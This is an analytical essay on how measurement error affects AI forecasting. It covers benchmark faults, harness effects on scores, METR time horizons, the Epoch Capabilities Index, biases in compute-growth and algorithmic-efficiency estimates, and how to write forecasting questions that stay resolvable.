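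OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks (27% of the set) and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34%). The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A rate of 80.3% means 587 tasks passed, but only 531 tasks are sound even on the lower count of broken tasks, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests account for only about 30 of the 200, so the model must have met hidden requirements on some of the others, either by guessing well or from memory.

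### The test setup

A harness is the software that connects a model to a benchmark, and it controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals they must work out. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 29.7-point gap is more than sixteen times the sampling error of the 500-task example.

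ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on an earlier model, describes the two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected, and between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting with the adapted one.

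Memory also explained much of the older GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble with these games. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning and cut off the older parts of long conversations, although OpenAI's models keep their reasoning in training and deployment.

Both harnesses give correct scores. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare developers' models on equal terms and the adapted one to see what a model can do with its developer's own memory features, and it now reports both scores. They measure different things, as do estimates of training compute that include or exclude synthetic data. The choice of harness can affect a forecaster's score as badly as a large measurement error. Someone who gave 90% to "GPT-6.2 Astra will score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3" gets a Brier score of 0.01 with one harness and 0.81 with the other.

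Results can also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the highest score in Epoch AI's own tests was 18.7%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

All these errors are relevant to a survey in which AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast developments in 2025. Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In five of the questions, respondents forecast the best benchmark score at the end of the year.

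| Benchmark | Best score at the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6%, first given as 66.3% | −12.6 points, first −6.3 |
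| FrontierMath | 2.0%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

The verdict on OSWorld is the easiest to overturn. Epoch AI called the median forecast "fairly close" when the outcome stood at 66.3%, but after publication it changed the outcome to 72.6%, which doubled the miss. With a tolerance of 10 points, the forecast would have been correct on the first figure and wrong on the second. OSWorld has 361 tasks, so the sampling error is about 2.4 points, much smaller than the 6.3-point revision. The benchmark had also changed since people made their forecasts, so anyone who extrapolated from a score of 24.5% was projecting progress on a somewhat different test. Its maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and about 10% of the instructions after that, and another 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the web.

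The RE-Bench outcome of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, designed the tasks so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a human expert. If the model had averaged 0.6 on the other two tasks, its overall score would have been (5 × 1.13 + 2 × 0.6)/7, or 0.98. If it had averaged 1.5, the overall score would have been 1.24. The median forecast of 1.1 would look reasonable in either case, but a question about whether AI would beat the human baseline could have resolved either way. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that one of them would have scored higher, so the near-perfect median may have been too low.

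The survey gave forecasters OpenAI's figure for o3 on FrontierMath but settled the question with Epoch AI's tests, which may make this forecast look like the best of the five. If the question had been settled with a developer's figure, and that figure had again been about six points higher than Epoch AI's, the outcome would have been 47% and the median would have missed by 7 points, as it did on SWE-bench Verified. The median also combined forecasts made before and after o3 appeared. Epoch AI puts the earlier group's median about 30% below the outcome and the later group's about 10% above it, so their errors partly cancelled.

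On SWE-bench Verified, the 7-point miss is four standard errors, too large for sampling error to explain. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were holding scores near 80%, since other analyses had put the error rate at 5–10% and models had between them solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's audit found faults in at least 16%. Models must have passed some of the faulty problems, because otherwise they could have solved at most 83.6% of the benchmark. A model that scored 80.9% overall would have scored 97% on the other 418 problems if it failed every faulty one, and 77% if it passed them all. If it passed 31, the number of near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, it would have scored 89%. The median forecast of 88% was too high for the published score, but it might have been right for a repaired benchmark.

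Only the Cybench verdict looks reliable. Cybench has just 40 tasks, so the standard error at a score of 82% is 6.1 points, but the forecast fell short by more than three times that.

Forecasters could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The range contained the outcome for 70.0% of forecasters on Cybench, 76.5% on FrontierMath, and between 85% and 87% on the other three benchmarks. More than 125 people gave a valid range for each question, but all the ranges for a question were scored against the same outcome. If the OSWorld outcome were changed from 66.3% to 72.6%, every range that contained 66.3% but ended below 72.6% would change from a hit to a miss.

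### METR's time horizons

Percentage scores stop being informative as models approach 100%. METR's time horizon has no such upper limit. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The tasks come from RE-Bench, a broader set of software tasks called HCAST, and a set of much shorter tasks called SWAA. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating success to the logarithm of human time, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

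The intervals around these figures are wide. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months. At that pace, the interval for Opus 4.5 spans a year of progress. In the same post, a main contributor to the original time horizon paper warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

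Much of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. The 2025 suite had only 14 tasks that take a person between one and four hours. If a model passes half of them, the standard error of that success rate is √(0.25/14), or about 13 percentage points. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the part of this error that is due to luck in each attempt. Later estimates use a larger suite, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls Time Horizon 1.1.

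An unusually easy long task raises the measured time horizon of every model that can do it. Because the models share this error, as in a paired comparison on an ordinary benchmark, the ranking of two models is more certain than their overlapping confidence intervals suggest. A question about which model has the longer horizon can therefore be resolved more reliably than one about whether a model will reach ten hours.

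Measured horizons also depend on how the curve is fitted. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a correction to its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% reduction is only about a month of progress at the pace above, but it could turn a recorded 11 hours into 8.8 and reverse the answer to whether a model had reached ten hours.

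### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes a different approach, combining the scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. By June 2026, Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks. The index assumes that a model with capability C, tested on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α, will on average score

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases beyond that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model with a capability of 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it should score 59%. Near the middle of the curve, an error of one percentage point in the score shifts the implied capability by 0.2 on ARC-AGI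 and by 0.5 on WeirdML.

Until November 2026, Epoch AI used a frequentist method to fit the index and published 90% confidence intervals. Its data from before the change give o3 a score of 147.1, with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5. The best reasoning models were improving by 14 points a year, so the interval spanned less than three months of progress.

The new Bayesian method starts with a wide range of possible values for each capability and difficulty, and uses the benchmark scores to narrow them to a probability distribution. The published ECI is the mean of that distribution, and the interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile. If the model's assumptions hold, the capability has a 90% chance of lying inside the interval. A 90% confidence interval supports only the weaker claim that 90% of intervals constructed the same way would contain the true value. The new method also estimates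 a separate noise level for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks count for less. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes the benefit as better-justified uncertainty, which could mean wider or narrower intervals.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that scores moved by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Comparisons changed more, because Epoch AI can now calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Readers couldn't calculate these probabilities from two separate intervals, which don't show how correlated the errors in the two scores are. A question about whether Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5 would presumably resolve Yes on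 the published scores, with a 28% chance that the answer is wrong.

ECI intervals look much tighter than METR's. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, so o3's 3.2-point interval equaled about 0.6 of a doubling. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 spans 3.5 doublings. Part of the reason is that METR estimates an absolute quantity, in hours, while the ECI only places models relative to one another. The current method fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 with no uncertainty, so any uncertainty about those two models appears in the other models' intervals instead.

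The fit uses all the data at once, so a model's ECI can shift when Epoch AI adds results for other models. It can also depend on small technical choices. The Bayesian method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters it as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. Under the formula, on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies 22. A model's other scores limit the effect, but less so as the best models reach 100% on more benchmarks.

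## How errors pass into growth rates and efficiency gains

Forecasters usually fit a line through the recorded values of many models and extend it. Errors in those values can change the line's slope, and the effect depends on which axis the uncertain quantity is on. In a study of how fast training compute grows, compute is on the vertical axis, plotted against time. In a study of how performance improves with compute, compute is on the horizontal axis, where random error biases the slope.

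### Independent errors in compute growth

To estimate compute growth, analysts usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date:

log(recorded compute) = a + b × date + error

The slope b is in orders of magnitude per year, so growth of 4.5-fold a year corresponds to a slope of 0.65. If the errors are independent of each other and of the date, they are as likely to tilt the line up as down, and the slope is right on average. It is less precise, however. The standard error of the slope due to measurement is

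σ/(√n × s)

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, n is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of their dates.

For 40 models spread evenly over five years, the standard deviation of their dates, s, is 1.44 years. If each compute estimate has an error of 0.61 orders of magnitude, the standard error of the growth rate is 0.61/(6.32 × 1.44), or 0.067 orders of magnitude per year. If the true growth rate is 4.5-fold a year, an analyst would estimate a rate between about 3.3-fold and 6-fold in 95% of cases. Extrapolating for three years multiplies compute by 37 at the lower rate and by about 220 at the higher. With an error of 0.30, the range narrows to between 3.9-fold and 5.2-fold a year.

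Real data also scatter because developers train models of very different sizes in the same year. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, fitted a line to 98 models from 2010 to 2022 that explained 70% of the variance in log compute. If the models were spread evenly over the period, the remaining scatter would be about 1.5 orders of magnitude, and a measurement error of 0.61 would account for only a sixth of its variance. The largest models are closer in size. For 19 large-scale models from 2016 to 2022, the same calculation gives a scatter of about 0.4 orders of magnitude, and an error of 0.30 would account for half the variance.

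### Errors that drift

The same percentage error in every record shifts the trend line up or down on a log scale but doesn't change its slope. If analysts underestimated the compute of all 40 models by 25%, they would still get the right growth rate. The slope changes only if the percentage error changes over time.

If analysts assume 40% utilization throughout, but actual utilization falls steadily from 40% to 20% over the five years because reinforcement learning takes up more of the training, their estimates start out correct and end at twice the true value. This adds log(2)/5 = 0.06 to the slope, so true growth of 4.5-fold a year appears as 5.2-fold. If the analysts instead count only pre-training, while post-training grows from almost nothing to half of the total, their last estimates are half the true value and growth appears as 3.9-fold.

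Drift doesn't add scatter around the trend line, so a reader can't detect it from how well the line fits. A change of estimation method can also cause drift. Imputing compute from benchmark scores tends to overstate it for newer models, so if a series switches to this method partway through, some algorithmic progress would appear as growth in compute.

### Why records run high

Many forecasting questions are about the largest training run, and the largest estimate tends to be too high even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten developers each train a model with the same compute, and analysts estimate each one with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.30 orders of magnitude. The largest estimate is then the one with the largest positive error. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean,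 so the apparent record is on average 1.54 × 0.30 = 0.46 orders of magnitude too high, a factor of 2.9.

The bias grows with the number of runs close to the top. It is a factor of 2.2 with five equal runs and 4.1 with thirty. If one run's true size is three times that of nine equal rivals, the bias is about 1.3. If the number of equal runs rose from five to thirty over five years, the bias would make true growth of 4.5-fold a year in the largest run appear as 5.1-fold.

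A chart on Dror Poleg's website shows the running maximum of estimated compute in Epoch AI's database since 2010. An overestimate stays in such a series until a larger figure replaces it, while an underestimate of the true leader never appears. Epoch AI has described Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. The estimate for Grok 3, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is close enough that ordinary estimation error could reverse their order.

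An unusually large early value can make later growth look slow. Sevilla and colleagues describe a 2021 analysis in which Lyzhov argued that compute growth had stalled. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017 and a game-playing system that used most of its compute to simulate games. If the recorded compute for AlphaGo Zero were three times the true value, the true increase would have been 4.5-fold.

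### Published growth rates

Estimates of compute growth have varied widely. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez used 15 systems to estimate a doubling time of 3.4 months (11.5-fold growth a year). Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.7 months (4.3-fold) for most models after 2010, but 9.9 months (2.3-fold) for a separate group of very large models that began with AlphaGo in late 2015. They attributed the earlier disagreements to small samples and to treating the two groups as one.

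Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of the compute doubling time for large models is fragile. They chose the group intuitively and justified it afterwards by how far each model's compute exceeded that of others of its time, so an overestimate of a model's compute could help to place it in the group. With 16 models, the interval for the doubling time was 7.7 to 17.1 months. In another fit, with 19 models and a slightly later start, it was 7.9 to 25.6 months. They acknowledged that the apparently slower growth might be noise.

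In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. It calculated intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples of models from the data, allowing repeats, and refitting the line to each one.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4-fold | 1.5 to 11.8 |
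| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | After a slowdown in 2018 | 4.2-fold | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest, with them | After a slowdown in 2018 | 3.3-fold | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | After a slowdown in mid-2020 | 5.0-fold | 3.1 to 7.3 |

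The choice of models affects estimated growth rates more than random error in the models' compute does. The growth-rate intervals for all notable models and for notable language models don't overlap, because language models started small and caught up with the largest systems around 2020. Leaving out two AlphaGo systems raises the recent growth rate of the largest models from 3.3-fold to 4.2-fold.

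The interval in the second row is wide, from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold, because it rests on only 27 months of data. An estimate this imprecise could not have revealed even a large change in the trend. Epoch AI also fitted a line to all notable models, allowing its slope to change once. The interval for the later slope ran from 3.9-fold to more than 100,000-fold a year, presumably because in some samples the change came so late that few models came after it.

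More recent figures are similar. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave 4.4-fold annual growth since 2010 as of September 2025. This is within the 2024 interval, so it is not evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5-fold annual growth since 2020 for the largest language models, with a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. In a separate analysis of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI found no significant difference in slope between the top 5, top 10 and top 15 models. The choice of cutoff therefore seems to matter little, but an assumption about utilization that drifted over time would affect all three groups alike.

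### Compute on the horizontal axis

Suppose a model's performance, y, rises by β for each order of magnitude of true compute. Call the logarithm of true compute x, the error e, and the logarithm of recorded compute w = x + e. An analyst who fits a line to y against w obtains the slope Cov(y, w)/Var(w). If the error is unrelated to performance and to true compute, the covariance is β × Var(x), just as it would be without error. But the variance of w is now Var(x) + Var(e), so

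observed slope = true slope × Var(x)/(Var(x) + Var(e))

Errors in recorded compute flatten the fitted line between compute and performance, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Models with very high recorded compute include a disproportionate number whose compute was overestimated, and these perform worse than expected. Models with very low recorded compute include a disproportionate number whose compute was underestimated, and these perform better than expected.

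For example, suppose a benchmark score truly rises by 10 points per order of magnitude, and the models' log compute has a standard deviation of 1. With an error of 0.61, the ratio is 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73, and the analyst finds a rise of 7.3 points. If the models are closer in compute, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio drops to 0.40 and the apparent rise to 4 points. Adding more models of the same kind narrows the confidence interval around the slope but doesn't correct the bias.

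Attenuation makes algorithmic progress look faster than it is. To estimate an efficiency gain, an analyst typically fits performance to both compute and date, then asks how much extra compute would improve performance as much as a year's progress does. If the analyst underestimates the benefit of compute, there is more improvement left to attribute to the date. Each point of improvement also appears to be worth more compute. Let h be the true efficiency gain and g the growth in compute, both in orders of magnitude per year, and let λ be the attenuation ratio among models released at the same time. The analyst will then estimate

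(h + g(1 − λ))/λ

Suppose efficiency improves 3-fold a year (h = 0.48 in log10 units), compute grows 4.5-fold a year (g = 0.65), and the log10 compute of models released at the same time has a standard deviation of 1. An error of 0.30 in log10 compute then raises the estimated efficiency gain to 3.8-fold a year, and an error of 0.61 raises it to 7.9-fold. The larger error more than doubles the estimated efficiency gain, whereas it only widened the range of estimated growth rates.

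Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested what errors on the horizontal axis do to a well-known scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted this law in 2022 to more than 400 language models, in a study known by the name of its largest model, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset were. The exponents α and β determine how quickly loss falls as N and D grow, respectively.

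Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately altered the parameter counts and refitted the law. Multiplying every count by the same number changed A but left α almost unchanged. Random errors lowered α and widened the intervals, as expected from attenuation. Compressing the differences between large and small models by a power s changed α by a factor of 1/s, so s = 0.9 would make it 11% too high. The study's practical advice, about 20 training tokens per parameter, still held under sizeable errors and under a real ambiguity of up to 15.2% in the original parameter counts.

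### Estimating the halving time of required compute

Algorithmic efficiency is often expressed as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance to fall by half. The most widely used estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They gathered more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 that had results on standard collections of text, but only about 230 had enough published detail to use.

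They adapted the Chinchilla law by replacing N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially over time. A model with a billion parameters in 2023 then counts as if it had more parameters than a model of the same size in 2015. Since compute is roughly 6ND, the two rates of improvement combine as

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

where T_N and T_D are the doubling times of effective parameters and effective data, and T_C is that of effective compute, which equals the halving time of required compute. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, required compute would halve every 8 months.

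Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the model by leaving out one data point at a time and predicting it from the rest. Their preferred version gave a halving time for required compute of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold. Combining the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. If the halving time were 1.5 months, required compute would fall 256-fold in a year.

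Attenuation was probably a minor problem here, because most of the models came from papers that reported their size and data, and the models' compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude. A bigger problem was that developers adopted better algorithms while they trained larger models, so the data contain little information about which of the two improved performance. Restricting the analysis to non-transformer models gave a halving time of 8.8 months, with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that algorithms got worse. The halving time goes to infinity as the rate of progress falls to zero, and becomes a large negative number when the rate drops just below zero, so it's safer to put the interval on the yearly rate.

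The often-repeated figure that algorithms improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023 comes from work by Ho and colleagues, who called it a naive extrapolation. Over nine years, their preferred halving time of 8.4 months gives an improvement of about 7,400-fold, and the ends of its interval give 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

### Gains that depend on scale

Calculating algorithmic progress from a single halving time assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without particular innovations. They define the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C).

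Most of the innovations tested saved less than half the compute, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total, but combining the innovations in one model gave 7.9-fold. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer. That gain grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one.

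Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to the scale of 2023 models, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, the move from the LSTM to an early transformer gives a 352-fold efficiency gain, a better balance between parameters and data gives 3.7-fold, and the remaining innovations give 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale and together account for 88% of the total's logarithm.

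This works out at 2.1-fold a year, which is slower than Ho and colleagues' central estimate but inside their interval. The yearly rates are easier to compare than the totals because the totals cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues describe a 6.5-fold gap between their 3,360-fold total and Ho and colleagues' earlier 22,000-fold, but at 2.1-fold a year the smaller total takes eleven years to accumulate, while the larger one covers nine.

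The new total also depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 scale. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25% and found that the scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain. The total is less certain because, by their figures, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Over five orders of magnitude, a 25% error in the exponent difference would change the result by a factor of about 2.7.

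If efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which algorithm an analyst uses as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year and increases only the compute. The model's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, because it is always about twice as efficient as one. A forecast of "3-fold efficiency gains per year" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies the baseline algorithm and the scale.

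The way economists measure productivity growth has the same weakness. They usually calculate it as the output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers treat algorithmic progress the same way, by assuming that capability equals algorithmic quality times training compute and solving for quality. It argues that this model is wrong because most gains have favoured large scales. As an extreme alternative, it describes algorithms that bring no further benefit until developers have enough compute to exploit them.

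Any calculation of this kind also carries errors in compute into efficiency. If capability is fixed and analysts record twice the true compute, they will find half the true efficiency. When Vladimir_Nesov lowered the compute estimate for Claude Opus 4.x by a factor of 4.2, the model's implied efficiency rose by the same factor. The product of compute and efficiency didn't change, so analysts can know combined progress better than how much of it came from either source.

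How much scale-dependence inflates a measured efficiency gain depends on how often the gain is measured. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the gain is 3.3-fold. But if the company trained the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 algorithms could match the result with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5-fold. The first calculation includes the new algorithms' benefit from extra compute.

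Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their algorithms every few months, with little growth in compute between comparisons, and concludes that their figures are only slightly inflated. He may be right about internal figures, but he has no company data to confirm this and asks companies to publish some. An outside study that compares today's models with a design from 2012 is at much greater risk of producing inflated figures.

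### An interval fifty times too narrow

A published interval may not cover even the random error. Hoffmann and colleagues used their scaling law to calculate the best model size for a given compute budget C, and reported that it grows in proportion to C^a, with a between 0.454 and 0.455.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their estimate of a was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. This gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the original. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so Hoffmann and colleagues would have needed about 600,000 training runs to get an interval as narrow as the one they reported, but they had between 400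 and 500.

A co-author of the original paper later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. It also stopped early on each bootstrap sample, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values. Their close agreement made them look precise.

Because of the mistake, the original fit implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit implies about 20, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 for publication added another error, which by itself changes the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 10^11 tokens.

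A rough check on the sample size would have exposed the problem with the interval, but other choices are harder for outsiders to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that changing the form of the equation, the training setup or the fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions. Many of the papers omitted details needed to reproduce their fits.

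### How trend studies allow for error

Bootstrapping, as in Epoch AI's 2024 study, already accounts for independent errors in compute, because those errors add to the scatter of the recorded values being resampled. Adding more random noise to each record would count them twice. But bootstrapping doesn't account for errors in shared assumptions. If analysts overestimated the utilization of all recent models, all 1,000 resamples would have that bias. Bootstrapping also can't add models that are missing from the database.

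Another approach is to filter out the least certain estimates, such as those for models labeled Speculative. In the example of 40 models with an error of 0.61, suppose ten have an error of only 0.30. If measurement error were the only source of scatter, those ten would give about as precise a slope as 40 models with the larger error. But models also differ in their true compute. If that adds a scatter of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the standard error of the slope is 0.13 with the ten and 0.09 with the 40, so dropping the others makes the estimate less precise. Filtering also removes mainly models from secretive developers.

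Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. They projected the total compute available for AI, assigned 30–40% of it to training models for release, and divided that among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017–2023. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, randomly varying the growth rate of total compute, the share that goes to the largest model, and the split between large and small models. The median forecast was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306.

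The interval reflects uncertainty in those inputs but not in the assumptions behind them, which Kumar and Manning varied separately.

| Assumption | Median number above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Largest model's share equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 50% | 137 | 88 to 287 |
| Equal weight on two sources for compute growth, instead of 1 to 3 | 195 | 115 to 363 |
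| 70–90% of compute goes to training | 221 | 132 to 380 |
| Much more of the compute goes to smaller models | 359 | 205 to 637 |

The last row shows a possible correction for small models missing from the database. Its median is above the top of the main published 90% interval, so readers who find the correction reasonable should give that interval little weight.

Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 24 historical counts from 2020 to 2023, all of which fell inside its 90% intervals. This is weaker support than it appears, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years, and for four of the counts both the forecast and the outcome were zero.

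Kumar and Manning added no noise to the compute of individual models. Since they fitted their method to recorded values, its output should be read as a forecast of recorded counts, which can differ from the true counts near the frontier. Suppose 15 models are spread evenly, on a log scale, over the order of magnitude just below 10^27 FLOP, and none is above it. If each estimate has an error of 0.30, analysts will on average record about two of them above the threshold, and there are no models above it that could be recorded below it to offset them. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number of models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 is also two. For thresholds well below the frontier, similar numbers of models lie on either side, so the errors mostly cancel.

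Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 in its median scenario, about 10 in a conservative one and about 80 in an aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's forecast for almost the same date is 24, with a 90% interval of 12 to 38. The central figures are close, but Epoch AI's range is more than twice as wide because its scenarios allow for large changes in investment and in the number of developers near the frontier.

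Each scenario has its own 80% interval, which accounts for uncertainty in the price of hardware, the length of training runs and the distribution of compute among models, but not in investment. Epoch AI assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, so a grader cannot score the range from 10 to 80 as a probability forecast without deciding how likely each scenario was. None of the inputs represents error in the recorded compute of existing models. The projections also cover only models that would qualify as notable. When Epoch AI published the projections, it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of those qualified.

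## Writing a question that survives an uncertain answer

A question writer can decide beforehand how to treat errors in the eventual estimate, though not make it more accurate. This involves defining the quantity, naming and ranking the sources, choosing which version of a figure counts, setting the threshold, and saying what happens if no figure is published. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened in September 2025 with detailed rules on most of these points. Forecasters give one probability for US developers and another for everyone else.

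### Defining the quantity

The title is about training a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027, but the developer must also publish the model by 31 May. A publication date is easier to check because outsiders seldom know when training ended, but it excludes models that are finished and unreleased. Vladimir_Nesov, replying to backslashN, expects Anthropic to begin a delayed pre-training run of perhaps 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in January 2027. If the run takes 90 to 165 days, the range Epoch AI gives for GPT-4.5, it will end between April and mid-July. Anthropic could therefore pass 10^27 FLOP before June and still publish the model too late to count.

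RAND doesn't define training compute, so the definition depends on who supplies the figure. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^26 FLOP on training and 3 × 10^26 on generating synthetic data. It can truthfully announce a total of 1.1 × 10^27, and the question resolves Yes. If the developer announces nothing and Epoch AI correctly estimates the training run at 8 × 10^26, the question resolves No.

Number formats will matter more on newer chips. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a developer who switched formats could more than quadruple its recorded compute. Someone who only wants the number of operations can ignore this, but someone who uses compute to measure resources would do better to ask for 16-bit equivalents where the format is known.

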